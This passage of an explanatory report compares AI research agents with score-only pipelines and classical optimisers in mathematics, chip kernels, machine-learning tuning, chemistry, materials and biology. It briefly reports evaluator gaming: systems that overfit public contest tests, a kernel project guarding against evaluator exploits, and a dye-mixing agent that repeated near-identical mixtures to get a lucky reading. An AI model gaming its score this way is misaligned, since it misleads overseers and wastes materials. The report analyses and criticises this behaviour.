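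OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances on 1 August 2026. According to Quanta Magazine, its then-unreleased model Astra had produced them, and they included solutions to three Erdős problems. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that having Lean proofs did not establish that all ten proved what they claimed to, although the early signs were good.

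His post also quotes a report that two other models, Sol and Fable, had since proved one of these results in ordinary chat windows. If that is right, a strong model can sometimes produce a research proof in a conversation, without the elaborate software that usually surrounds an agent. It also suggests that much of the achievement was picking a question the model could answer.

Agents have the advantage on long proofs because a pass-or-fail score gives little information, and agents can learn much more between evaluations. A pipeline is still a sensible way to prove short lemmas that fit in one prompt, and it will work for longer proofs as models improve.

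### Kernels, compilers and chips

Engineers can score a program's speed by running and timing it. AlphaEvolve has engineering uses beyond data-centre scheduling. Pelleriti and colleagues cite Magellan, which uses AlphaEvolve to find better rules for compilers (the programs that translate code into machine instructions), and ArchAgent, which searches for new computer architectures.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (Gorantala, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes one such project in detail. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with data it can't read, but it makes the calculation hundreds to many thousands of times more demanding. The aim was to make the encryption's kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic, run faster on Google's own AI chips.

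The evaluator ran every candidate program on a real chip, rejected it if it gave wrong answers, and otherwise scored it by its running time. It also returned a record of how the program used the chip's memory and arithmetic units. AlphaEvolve's model therefore got much of the information that an agent would have had to measure for itself.

After 24 hours on 100 chips, the central operation in one encryption scheme took 4 milliseconds instead of 10. Two operations in another scheme became 1.31 and 1.18 times as fast. The biggest single gain came from deleting a conversion to 8-bit integers, which was unnecessary because the values ran only from 0 to 255 and already fitted the format in use.

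The researchers needed several attempts to get an accurate score. Optimising one multiplication step in isolation didn't make the complete operation faster, so they timed the whole operation instead. Their early tests also missed some entries in a lookup table, and they had to cover every entry to prevent exploits of the evaluator. A programmer still reviews the winning code before it is added to the library, because nobody has a reliable automatic way to check that it does the same thing as the old code.

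An agent could not easily have saved on evaluations here. The only sure way to tell how fast a kernel runs on a chip is to run it there, so the agent's private tests would have used about as many resources as the official ones. In the break-even calculation, t would have been close to c. A simulated processor, like the one Farahbakhsh and colleagues used, removes this obstacle.

On contest problems, even an exact score can mislead. Entrants see their results on public tests, but hidden tests decide the final ranking. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the best programs from 30 combinations of system and problem on the hidden tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted (done well on the public tests at the expense of the hidden ones) on at least 30% of their problems. In one contest, OpenEvolve's search gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden tests, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610 although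 its public score had gone up. An agent could notice the problem sooner if it generated fresh test cases and checked its programs against them.

For a single kernel, a pipeline can still compete with an agent as long as the evaluator returns a detailed performance record. Pipelines are less suited to work on a whole compiler, because a change may depend on code in many files and the task no longer fits in one prompt. Chip design probably favours agents too, because full simulations are slow and rougher models can stand in for them. But a finished chip is harder to patch than a program, which is a good reason to keep people in charge of the final check.

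### Machine-learning research with one metric

Many machine learning problems have a ready-made score, because researchers can change how a model trains and measure how well it performs. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, built a small public experiment called autoresearch around this. An agent repeatedly edits the training script of a language model with about 50 million parameters. The score is the number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better.

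*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared this agent with classical methods for choosing hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, such as the model's depth or learning rate. The classical methods could change only 14 settings, while the agent could rewrite the code. Each method had three runs of 24 hours of training time, and each trial trained a model for five minutes. The starting script scored about 0.991.

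| Method | What it could change | Average best score (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 |
| Centaur with a very small Qwen model | 14 settings | 0.9766 ± 0.0008 |
| TPE, a classical method | 14 settings | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | The code | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 |
| CMA-ES, a classical method | 14 settings | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 |
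| Agent with a mid-sized Qwen model | The code | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 |
| Random choice | 14 settings | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 |
| Agent with a mid-sized Qwen model | 14 settings | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the agent falls short of the best classical method even with Opus 4.6. The difference of 0.0002 is far smaller than the variation between runs, so it is fairer to call the result a tie. But the comparison left out the time language models take to reply, which gives the agent an advantage.

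When the agent had to choose from the same 14 settings, it settled early on a narrow range of values and hardly improved on the starting script. Two other language-model methods tried widely different settings, and about half or more of their trials ran out of memory. TPE, which models the difference between good and bad trials, ran out of memory in only 11% of trials. Ferreira and colleagues think that small and mid-sized language models have trouble keeping track of many past results, whereas a classical optimiser stores what it has learned as numbers.

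Centaur combines CMA-ES with a language model. CMA-ES draws settings from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts the distribution towards those that work. On 30% of trials, the language model is given the distribution, the best results so far and the latest trials, and can replace the proposed settings with its own. It nearly always does. CMA-ES then updates the distribution using the result, regardless of which of them proposed the settings. Centaur, the best system in this comparison, was a score-only pipeline because the language model only submits candidates.

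At $3 an hour, a five-minute trial costs 25 cents, about six times the break-even price from the bin-packing runs. The high price still gave the agent no advantage, because it used about as many trials as TPE (302 against 317). It seems to have had no cheaper way to test an idea than running a full trial. Expensive trials favour the method that learns most from each one, and for tuning a short list of numbers, that can be a classical optimiser.

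Most research involves choices that don't fit in such a list. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026), two agents ran 10,469 experiments over 27 days on detecting collisions in dashcam videos, choosing the system's components as well as its settings. Differences between architectures explained 94% of the variation in results, and settings within an architecture explained 6%. After 50 experiments, the agents reached an average precision of 0.985, compared with 0.965 for random choices from the same options.

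These figures warrant caution. Li gives the best result as 0.9245 in one table and reports values above 0.98 in another, without explaining the difference. TPE could choose only from configurations the agents had already created, so the comparison wasn't fair. The agents also submitted structured lists of choices for the system to train and score, much as a model in a pipeline would. The study is therefore better evidence that knowledge of architectures helps than that agents need more control over the search.

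Li also found that much of the progress over the full 27 days came from fixing four bugs in the experimental system. Language models that could read the error messages repaired 52 of 64 crashed experiments on the first attempt, which an optimiser that sees only scores couldn't have done.

*Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) combines the two approaches the other way around. Its agent, Sara, directs the search but can consult a statistical model of past results before each decision. This would address the weakness that Ferreira and colleagues found, without confining the agent to a list.

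When the choices fit in a short list of settings, a classical optimiser or a hybrid like Centaur is the better option, since the scores contain nearly everything there is to learn. The case for agents is stronger when the useful changes are to the code or the architecture, but a weak model is a poor choice for that work. With the smallest Qwen model, the code-editing agent scored 0.9910, almost the same as its starting score.

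## Chemistry, materials and biology, where an experiment gives the score

A laboratory test uses chemicals and instrument time, and the result may arrive the next day or, in medicine, years later. Results are also noisy, and the calculations used in their place can be wrong.

### What an experimental score is worth

When experiments are slow, the time an agent spends thinking is a weaker argument against using it. In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a robot took about four and a half minutes to mix and measure a dye solution, while the agent took 19 seconds to choose the next one. The furnaces in *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) need 21 hours for a heating cycle. The cost of the model also matters less, since Qin's agent cost about 14 cents per mixture, which is little compared with the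 price of most laboratory tests.

But an agent in a laboratory usually has no easy way to test an idea privately before running the experiment that gives the score. Between experiments it can read, simulate and reanalyse old results, but it can only test a reaction by running it.

Noise makes the top score unreliable. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues tested thousands of mixtures that produce protein without living cells. At first, copies of the same mixture differed by more than 40%. After staff changed some stock solutions, the typical variation fell to 17%, and averaging four copies of each mixture would halve that to 8.5%. Even with that averaging, if 1,000 mixtures were equally good, luck alone would make the best one look about 28% better than it is. A laboratory therefore has to retest its winners, as Smith and colleagues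 did.

Calculations avoid the wait and noise of experiments, but they can miss the property that chemists want. In *La Agente Óptima*, Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026) had an agent search for rare light-emitting molecules in which two excited states have swapped their usual energy order. The agent evaluated molecules with a calculation that needed little computing. It ranked them well but didn't usefully reproduce the swap, so its values couldn't show whether a molecule had the property. *Catalyst-Agent* (2026) describes an agent that screens catalysts by calculating how strongly molecules stick to the catalysts' surfaces. When it succeeded, it needed between one and 3.5 attempts on average, but success meant a calculated energy in the right range. A real catalyst also has to be possible to make and survive use.

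Sometimes a score is missing. In another of Möller's experiments, the agent looked for a mixture of ethanol and detergent whose droplets meet a surface at an angle of 65°. A program the agent had written recorded every failed measurement as 180°, far from the target. One failure was a mixture with 60% ethanol, which the equipment couldn't make. After that, the optimiser's next eight suggestions were all below 20% ethanol, well away from the promising region. Two later failures were good mixtures that the camera misread because a light had moved.

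A fixed search has to accept a number like that. When the agent reviewed the results, it recognised that a failed measurement is missing data and proposed restarting with the 18 valid results. But it was correcting its own mistake, and a person had to find the problem with the light. The search ended at 67.8°, and the agent concluded that these two ingredients probably couldn't reach the target.

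### Proteins and molecules

Many protein-design tools generate many candidates and filter them before any lab work. Suppose a company wants a small protein that sticks to a particular spot on a virus. One model generates possible shapes, and another writes sequences of amino acids that should fold into them. A third model, such as AlphaFold, predicts how each sequence will fold and whether the protein will fit the target. The software discards a design if its predicted structure differs from the intended one or if the prediction has low confidence. Staff order DNA for the best few dozen designs, make the proteins and measure how well they bind, often in a single batch.

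Up to that batch, this is a score-only pipeline with a structure predictor as its evaluator. The filter can be useful without being very accurate. Suppose one design in 1,000 would work, and the filter passes half of the good designs and 1% of the bad ones. The share of good designs among those that pass is

0.5 × 0.001 / (0.5 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 4.8%

Fifty laboratory tests would then find at least one good design 91% of the time, compared with 5% without the filter.

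This calculation assumes that designs fail independently, but designs for the same target share the predictor's errors. If half of all targets have a hit rate of 10% and the other half have a hit rate of zero, the average is still about 5%, but 50 tests per target will produce a hit for only about half of the targets. A reported average hit rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of targets that had no hits.

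If the predictor misjudges a target, more candidates from the same generator won't help. An agent might help by choosing another spot on the target, using a different predictor or checking whether the laboratory produced the proteins at all. But with one batch of tests, it gets only one chance to learn from experimental results. On this reasoning, design pipelines should remain competitive while laboratories test in single batches, and agents should become more useful as repeated rounds get cheaper. Smith and colleagues suggest their low-cost method of making proteins as a complement to design tools, which would help lower the cost of each round.

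For small molecules, agents have so far been more clearly useful in setting up a search than in finding better candidates. Möller's agent used a catalogue of fragments that chemists can combine into 462,672 possible laser dyes. It worked out from the catalogue how the fragments fit together, which had previously required an expert to write a dedicated program. It began with 360 molecules, widened the search to 2,592 after 16 results, and repaired its evaluator when a configuration error stopped it. A conventional optimiser chose most of the candidates. The model cost $24.40, and the results were again calculations.

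The same agent searched for porous materials that could separate two gases. It found that only 420 of the 2,800 theoretical combinations of building blocks could be assembled, and it rebuilt the search around those. This was a sensible change that a fixed search would not have made, but the best score rose only from 0.487 to 0.502 over the whole campaign.

### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, ran the best-known test of computed materials predictions, and that test is also a reason to be cautious about automatic scores. The lab tried to make inorganic compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026) reports that language models trained on the literature proposed the first recipes, and an algorithm called ARROWS improved the recipes using the experimental results. The A-Lab was therefore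 a closed-loop laboratory, but its search was largely fixed.

In November 2023, its developers reported making 41 new compounds from 58 targets after 17 days of operation, a success rate of 71%. Robert Palgrave of University College London soon pointed to "very serious problems" with the analysis, Chemistry World reported. He then examined the work with Leslie Schoop of Princeton. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the work as an example of the pitfalls of materials discovery in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*.

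One dispute was about how the A-Lab identified its materials. The lab fired X-rays at each powder and compared the resulting pattern with the one expected for the target. An unfamiliar pattern can come from a new material or from a mixture of two crystal structures (Helix, 2026). According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, defended the main result but conceded that a person could analyse the patterns better.

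The other dispute was about the word "novel". In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that they meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They also reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes, but X-rays alone were inconclusive for the other four. They removed one more compound because the training data had included it by mistake.

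Removing that compound from the list of targets as well would make the corrected success rate 36 out of 57, or 63%. Helix gives a misattribution rate of 12%, which matches five of the original 41. That rate is slightly harsh, because an inconclusive result may still be correct. The correction upholds most of the syntheses but withdraws the broader claim of novelty. It also shows that computed predictions can guide a robot to real compounds fairly often. A failed synthesis doesn't refute a prediction, since a different recipe might have worked.

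Replacing the A-Lab's search with an agent would not have settled the four inconclusive cases, which need another kind of measurement.

### Agents in the A-Lab's successor

Fei and colleagues, several of whom worked on the original A-Lab, built a version of it inside a nitrogen-filled glovebox for materials that air would ruin. They looked for lithium compounds with the spinel crystal structure that conduct ions well enough to be useful in solid-state batteries. People designed the first 77 samples and 12 later ones, and agents built on GPT-5 designed the other 263. Robots mixed and heated the powders, but people sealed samples for the X-ray machine and helped with the electrical measurements.

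One agent looked for odd results and proposed experiments to explain them, while another looked for patterns and extended them to new compositions. The first agent noticed signs of unreacted ingredients in the X-ray pattern of an early manganese–scandium sample. It raised the heating temperature in steps, and a closely related composition reached 0.144 millisiemens per centimetre, compared with 0.046 before. A search based only on conductivity would probably have rated this combination mediocre.

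The agents also noticed when a good score was misleading. A compound with five metals conducted well, but 15–30% of the sample was a different material that is itself a fast conductor. The agents tried repeatedly but could not remove this impurity without losing conductivity, so the conductivity probably comes from the impurity. They also often attributed differences to the arrangement of the metal atoms, but the laboratory had no instrument to check this.

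Fei and colleagues report that the share of successful samples rose fourfold, from one of the agents' first 75 samples (1.33%) to four of their last 75 (5.33%). If the true success rate had stayed the same, the last 75 would have done at least this well about 18% of the time. The pattern-finding agent also began to use Bayesian optimisation after the 289th sample, so the last 75 samples mostly come from a combination of agent and optimiser. None of the 77 samples that people designed met the standard, but many of those were meant to test the equipment or provide starting data. The campaign shows that agents can run such a search and reason sensibly about its failures, but it doesn't show that they do better than a fixed search.

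### Bayesian optimisation against language models

Chemists who want a higher yield usually have a number to improve and some settings to change, such as temperature, time and ingredients. King lists Bayesian optimisation among the methods that self-driving laboratories commonly use for this. For each untested set of conditions, a statistical model gives a predicted result μ and an uncertainty σ. A common rule then picks the experiment with the largest expected improvement over the best result so far, f*:

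EI = (μ − f*)Φ(z) + σφ(z), where z = (μ − f*)/σ

Here Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and the density of the standard bell curve. Suppose the best yield so far is 60%. Conditions predicted to yield 62 ± 1% have an expected improvement of 2.0 percentage points, while conditions predicted to yield 55 ± 15% have an expected improvement of 3.8 points. The method tests the less certain conditions because they have a better chance of a large gain.

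*Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) argues that language models should be compared with methods like this, since beating random search proves little. Qin and colleagues made such a comparison on a physical robot. Each system had to mix red, yellow and blue dye with water until the mixture matched a target's light absorption at three wavelengths. The agent, Claude Opus 5, could run Python code between experiments but had no web access. Its instructions called the quantities x and y, which hid the fact that the task involved colour.

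The table gives the number of mixtures each method needed to match the target within the instrument's error. Each method had 48 attempts per target.

| Target | Bayesian optimisation | Of these, after its 12 random starting mixtures | Agent | Of these, after its 5 starting mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 9 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 34 | 22 | 23 | 18 |
| 3 | Not reached | – | 11 | 6 |

The agent won on all three targets, but much of its lead on the first two came from a shorter and better-planned start. It tested an equal mixture and then each liquid by itself, while the optimiser spent 12 attempts on random mixtures. A person could give the optimiser the same start. The agent also fitted curves that level off at high concentrations, as the measurements did, whereas the optimiser used a general-purpose model with default settings. Each method was run once per target, and if the two were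 equally good, the agent would still win all three one time in eight.

Once the agent decided that only noise remained, it repeated nearly identical mixtures to try to get a lucky reading. For one target, it ran simulations to find the best way to get one. This is a mild exploit of the evaluator. It wasted only some dye here, but it would waste money in a laboratory with expensive samples.

*Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers* (MacKnight, Regio and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with Bayesian optimisation on six datasets in which chemists had already tested every combination (768 to 5,684 per dataset). It recommends language models for choosing among many named ingredients when few experiments can be run, and Bayesian optimisation for continuous settings, several goals at once or unfamiliar chemistry. The language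 models may have seen some of these results in training, which would inflate their performance. The University of Liverpool's *Can We Automate Scientific Reasoning in Closed Loop Experiments* reports that language models alone sometimes beat both Bayesian optimisation and combinations of the two.

The language model did worse than people in a harder test, which Möller and colleagues summarise. Andrew Cooper's group at Liverpool gave a model and a team of chemists 160 experiments each to find a good catalyst in a search with 25 dimensions. The model concentrated on a narrow set of recipes and made reasoning errors that only people caught. The chemists explored more widely and found a catalyst that was more active on average than those from two runs of the model. They spent 34.7 hours thinking, about 13 minutes per experiment, while the model took about an hour in total. If each experiment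 is expensive, a better catalyst is worth that extra time.

Some agents may not learn from experiments at all. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) describes a check that shuffles the results so that each experiment gets the outcome of another. An agent that learns from its data should then make different choices. Two systems, BioDiscoveryAgent and LLAMBO, often chose the same experiments as before, so they were relying on knowledge from training. Such an agent controls the search but gets none of the benefit that Gwern predicts. Qin's agent can't have worked this way, because it could not have identified the mixture that matched the target without the results.

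The goal of the search also matters. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested whether systems could work out the mechanism of a reaction by choosing informative experiments. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified more mechanisms than Bayesian optimisation, but ordinary Bayesian optimisation is a weak baseline for this task because it looks for a high value rather than an explanation. A fixed search that used simulation tools to pick the most informative experiment did better than Gemini.

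The most practical arrangement may be an agent that supervises an optimiser. Möller and colleagues tested this on a light-driven reaction with seven settings and compared it with an earlier campaign in which people directed the optimiser on the same equipment. The agent raised the yield to 58.8% in 23 experiments, while the human-directed campaign reached 70.9% in 50. At equal spending on materials, the human-directed campaign was still ahead, at 63.9%. The agent's campaign cost 13% less overall, including $110 for the model, and used 39% as much starting material. Only two of its experiments produced nothing, compared with 27 in the human-directed campaign.

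Which campaign was better depends on what a chemist wants. *Large language models as uncertainty-calibrated optimizers for experimental discovery* (2025) notes that a single best reaction has limited practical value, because a chemist may prefer a slightly lower yield with cheaper or safer ingredients. The agent's operators first asked for greener conditions as well as yield. They later dropped the request for greener conditions, and the agent carried its data over to the new search. The operators sent it 69 messages over five days, so it was far from unattended.

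When an experiment has only a few numerical settings to adjust, a well-tuned optimiser should perform nearly as well as an agent. Agents help more when someone has to set up the search, change its goal or find out why a result looks wrong.

### GPT-5 in Ginkgo's laboratory

The largest of these experiments was OpenAI's work with Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston. The aim was to lower the total cost per gram of one fluorescent protein made by cell-free protein synthesis, which uses the contents of broken-up bacteria to make protein in a tube. The mixture contains DNA, salts, sugars, amino acids and other ingredients.

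GPT-5 chose the amounts of the variable ingredients, analysed the results, wrote notebook entries and proposed hypotheses. It also suggested more than 20 new ingredients, several of which were in the best mixtures. Ginkgo's robots tested 29,527 of GPT-5's mixtures in six rounds over six months. The cheapest mixture made protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the best published recipe ($698), and produced 27% more protein per litre.

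Ginkgo's staff did more than load the machines. They wrote all the robot protocols, adjusted the stock solutions and bought the suggested ingredients that were available. Between the third and fourth rounds, they also switched to a different DNA design and improved the bacterial extract. Software checked every plate design before it ran, and only two of 480 plates were badly flawed. On one, a unit-conversion error left every well containing only two sugars.

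Part of the saving came from using less extract and DNA, which apparently wasn't GPT-5's decision. These two ingredients account for more than 90% of the published recipe's cost. According to the methods section, the reactions normally used 25% extract and a fixed amount of DNA, both lower than in the published recipe. The published costs and yields imply that this saved about $330 per litre. With the old yield and no other change, the cost would have fallen from $698 to about $560 a gram, roughly half of the total improvement. But using less extract would normally reduce the yield, so GPT-5's mixtures had to make up for that.

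For the first three rounds, GPT-5 submitted plates and got yields back, much like the model in a score-only pipeline. From the fourth round it also had a computer, internet access, detailed measurements and the paper with the rival recipe, which made it a discovery agent. Results improved sharply in that round, but the new DNA and extract arrived at the same time, so the improvement isn't good evidence for agents. Smith and colleagues compared their mixtures with a published recipe, so nobody can tell whether Bayesian optimisation would have done as well with 29,527 tests.

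The robots scored mixtures in plates with 384 tiny wells, but this score was a proxy, because the $422 result comes from larger tubes that people filled by hand, where the mixture gets more oxygen. The cheapest mixture in tubes made only 0.29 grams per litre in the wells, while another mixture made 0.78 in the wells but slightly less than the cheapest one in tubes. When staff tried one of the best mixtures on twelve other proteins, only six reached a clearly visible level.

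This project gave the model a lot of control over the search, but the model could act on the laboratory only by filling in a form that the software checked. In Möller's flow-chemistry system, software similarly rejected impossible requests, and a technician had to confirm the position of the vials. King warns that a wrong command in a laboratory can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or create a safety hazard. Such limits restrict an agent's scientific freedom very little, so a laboratory has little reason to do without them.

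### Biology and medicine without a single score

Many biological questions have no single number to maximise. A researcher who asks why some patients' cells resist a drug wants an explanation that fits several kinds of evidence and predicts new results. A drug must reach the right tissue, work at a safe dose, remain stable and be possible to manufacture. Any formula that combines these requirements into one score relies on guesses about how much each requirement matters, and a search that optimises the formula will exploit any errors in those guesses.

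Score-only pipelines can handle parts of such a problem, like finding molecules that bind to a chosen protein. Someone still has to choose the protein, notice a strange result and decide which explanation to test next. People do this now, and agents like Robin have begun to share the work. People and agents are therefore better suited than pipelines to the problem as a whole, but agents have a poor record of judging their own research, which is a reason to keep people involved.

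Removing people will speed up medicine less than it speeds up laboratory work. A new drug normally goes through several stages of trials, in which doctors watch for harm and wait to see whether patients improve. Ethics committees have to approve the trials, participants have to consent, and regulators decide whether the evidence justifies a licence. If it takes two years to find a drug and eight to test and license it, an agent that found drugs instantly would make the whole process only 1.25 times as fast.

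Choosing better drug candidates could matter more than choosing them faster. If one in ten drugs that enter trials succeeds, developers need ten attempts on average for each approval. Raising the rate to 15% would reduce that to fewer than seven. An agent that combined genetic, laboratory and patient data might achieve this, as might a better prediction tool that helps people choose among candidates. A system that produced more candidates, but not ones more likely to succeed, would lengthen the queue for trials.

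### The laboratory domains compared

In the table, an asterisk marks a verdict that rests on reasoning alone, without a direct comparison between agents and fixed searches.

| Domain | Cost of a score | Faithfulness of the score | Value of choosing one's own experiments | Best evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein design | Low for a prediction, high for a batch of laboratory tests | Predictions can fail for a whole target | Low with one batch, higher with many rounds | The logic of filtering | Pipelines stay competitive* |
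| Molecules and catalysts scored by calculation | Low to moderate | Can miss the property itself | Moderate, mainly for fixing the set-up | Computed searches by Möller and colleagues | Fixed search, with an agent to set it up* |
| New inorganic materials | About a day per heating cycle | Doubtful if X-rays are the only check | High when a failure has a cause that measurements can reveal | The A-Lab's correction and the campaign by Fei and colleagues | Agents with an optimiser and human checks* |
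| Reactions and mixtures with a few numerical settings | Minutes to hours | Good for the quantity measured | Small to moderate | Dye tests by Qin and colleagues | Agent ahead in one small test, but a tuned optimiser may catch up |
| Reactions with many possible ingredients | Minutes to days | Good for yield, poor for practicality | Moderate if the chemistry is familiar | MacKnight and colleagues, and the Liverpool catalyst test | Language models on small budgets, with chemists ahead in the hardest test |
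| Cell-free protein synthesis | Usually 20 hours, with thousands of tests in parallel | Good for one protein in one type of vessel | Unknown | Smith and colleagues | Undecided without a fixed search for comparison |
| Open-ended biology | Days to months | No single score exists | High | Individual cases such as Robin | Agents working with people* |
| Clinical medicine | Years | High for the outcomes a trial measures | High in principle, but ethics and regulation limit it | The structure of clinical trials | People decide, and either design can supply candidates* |
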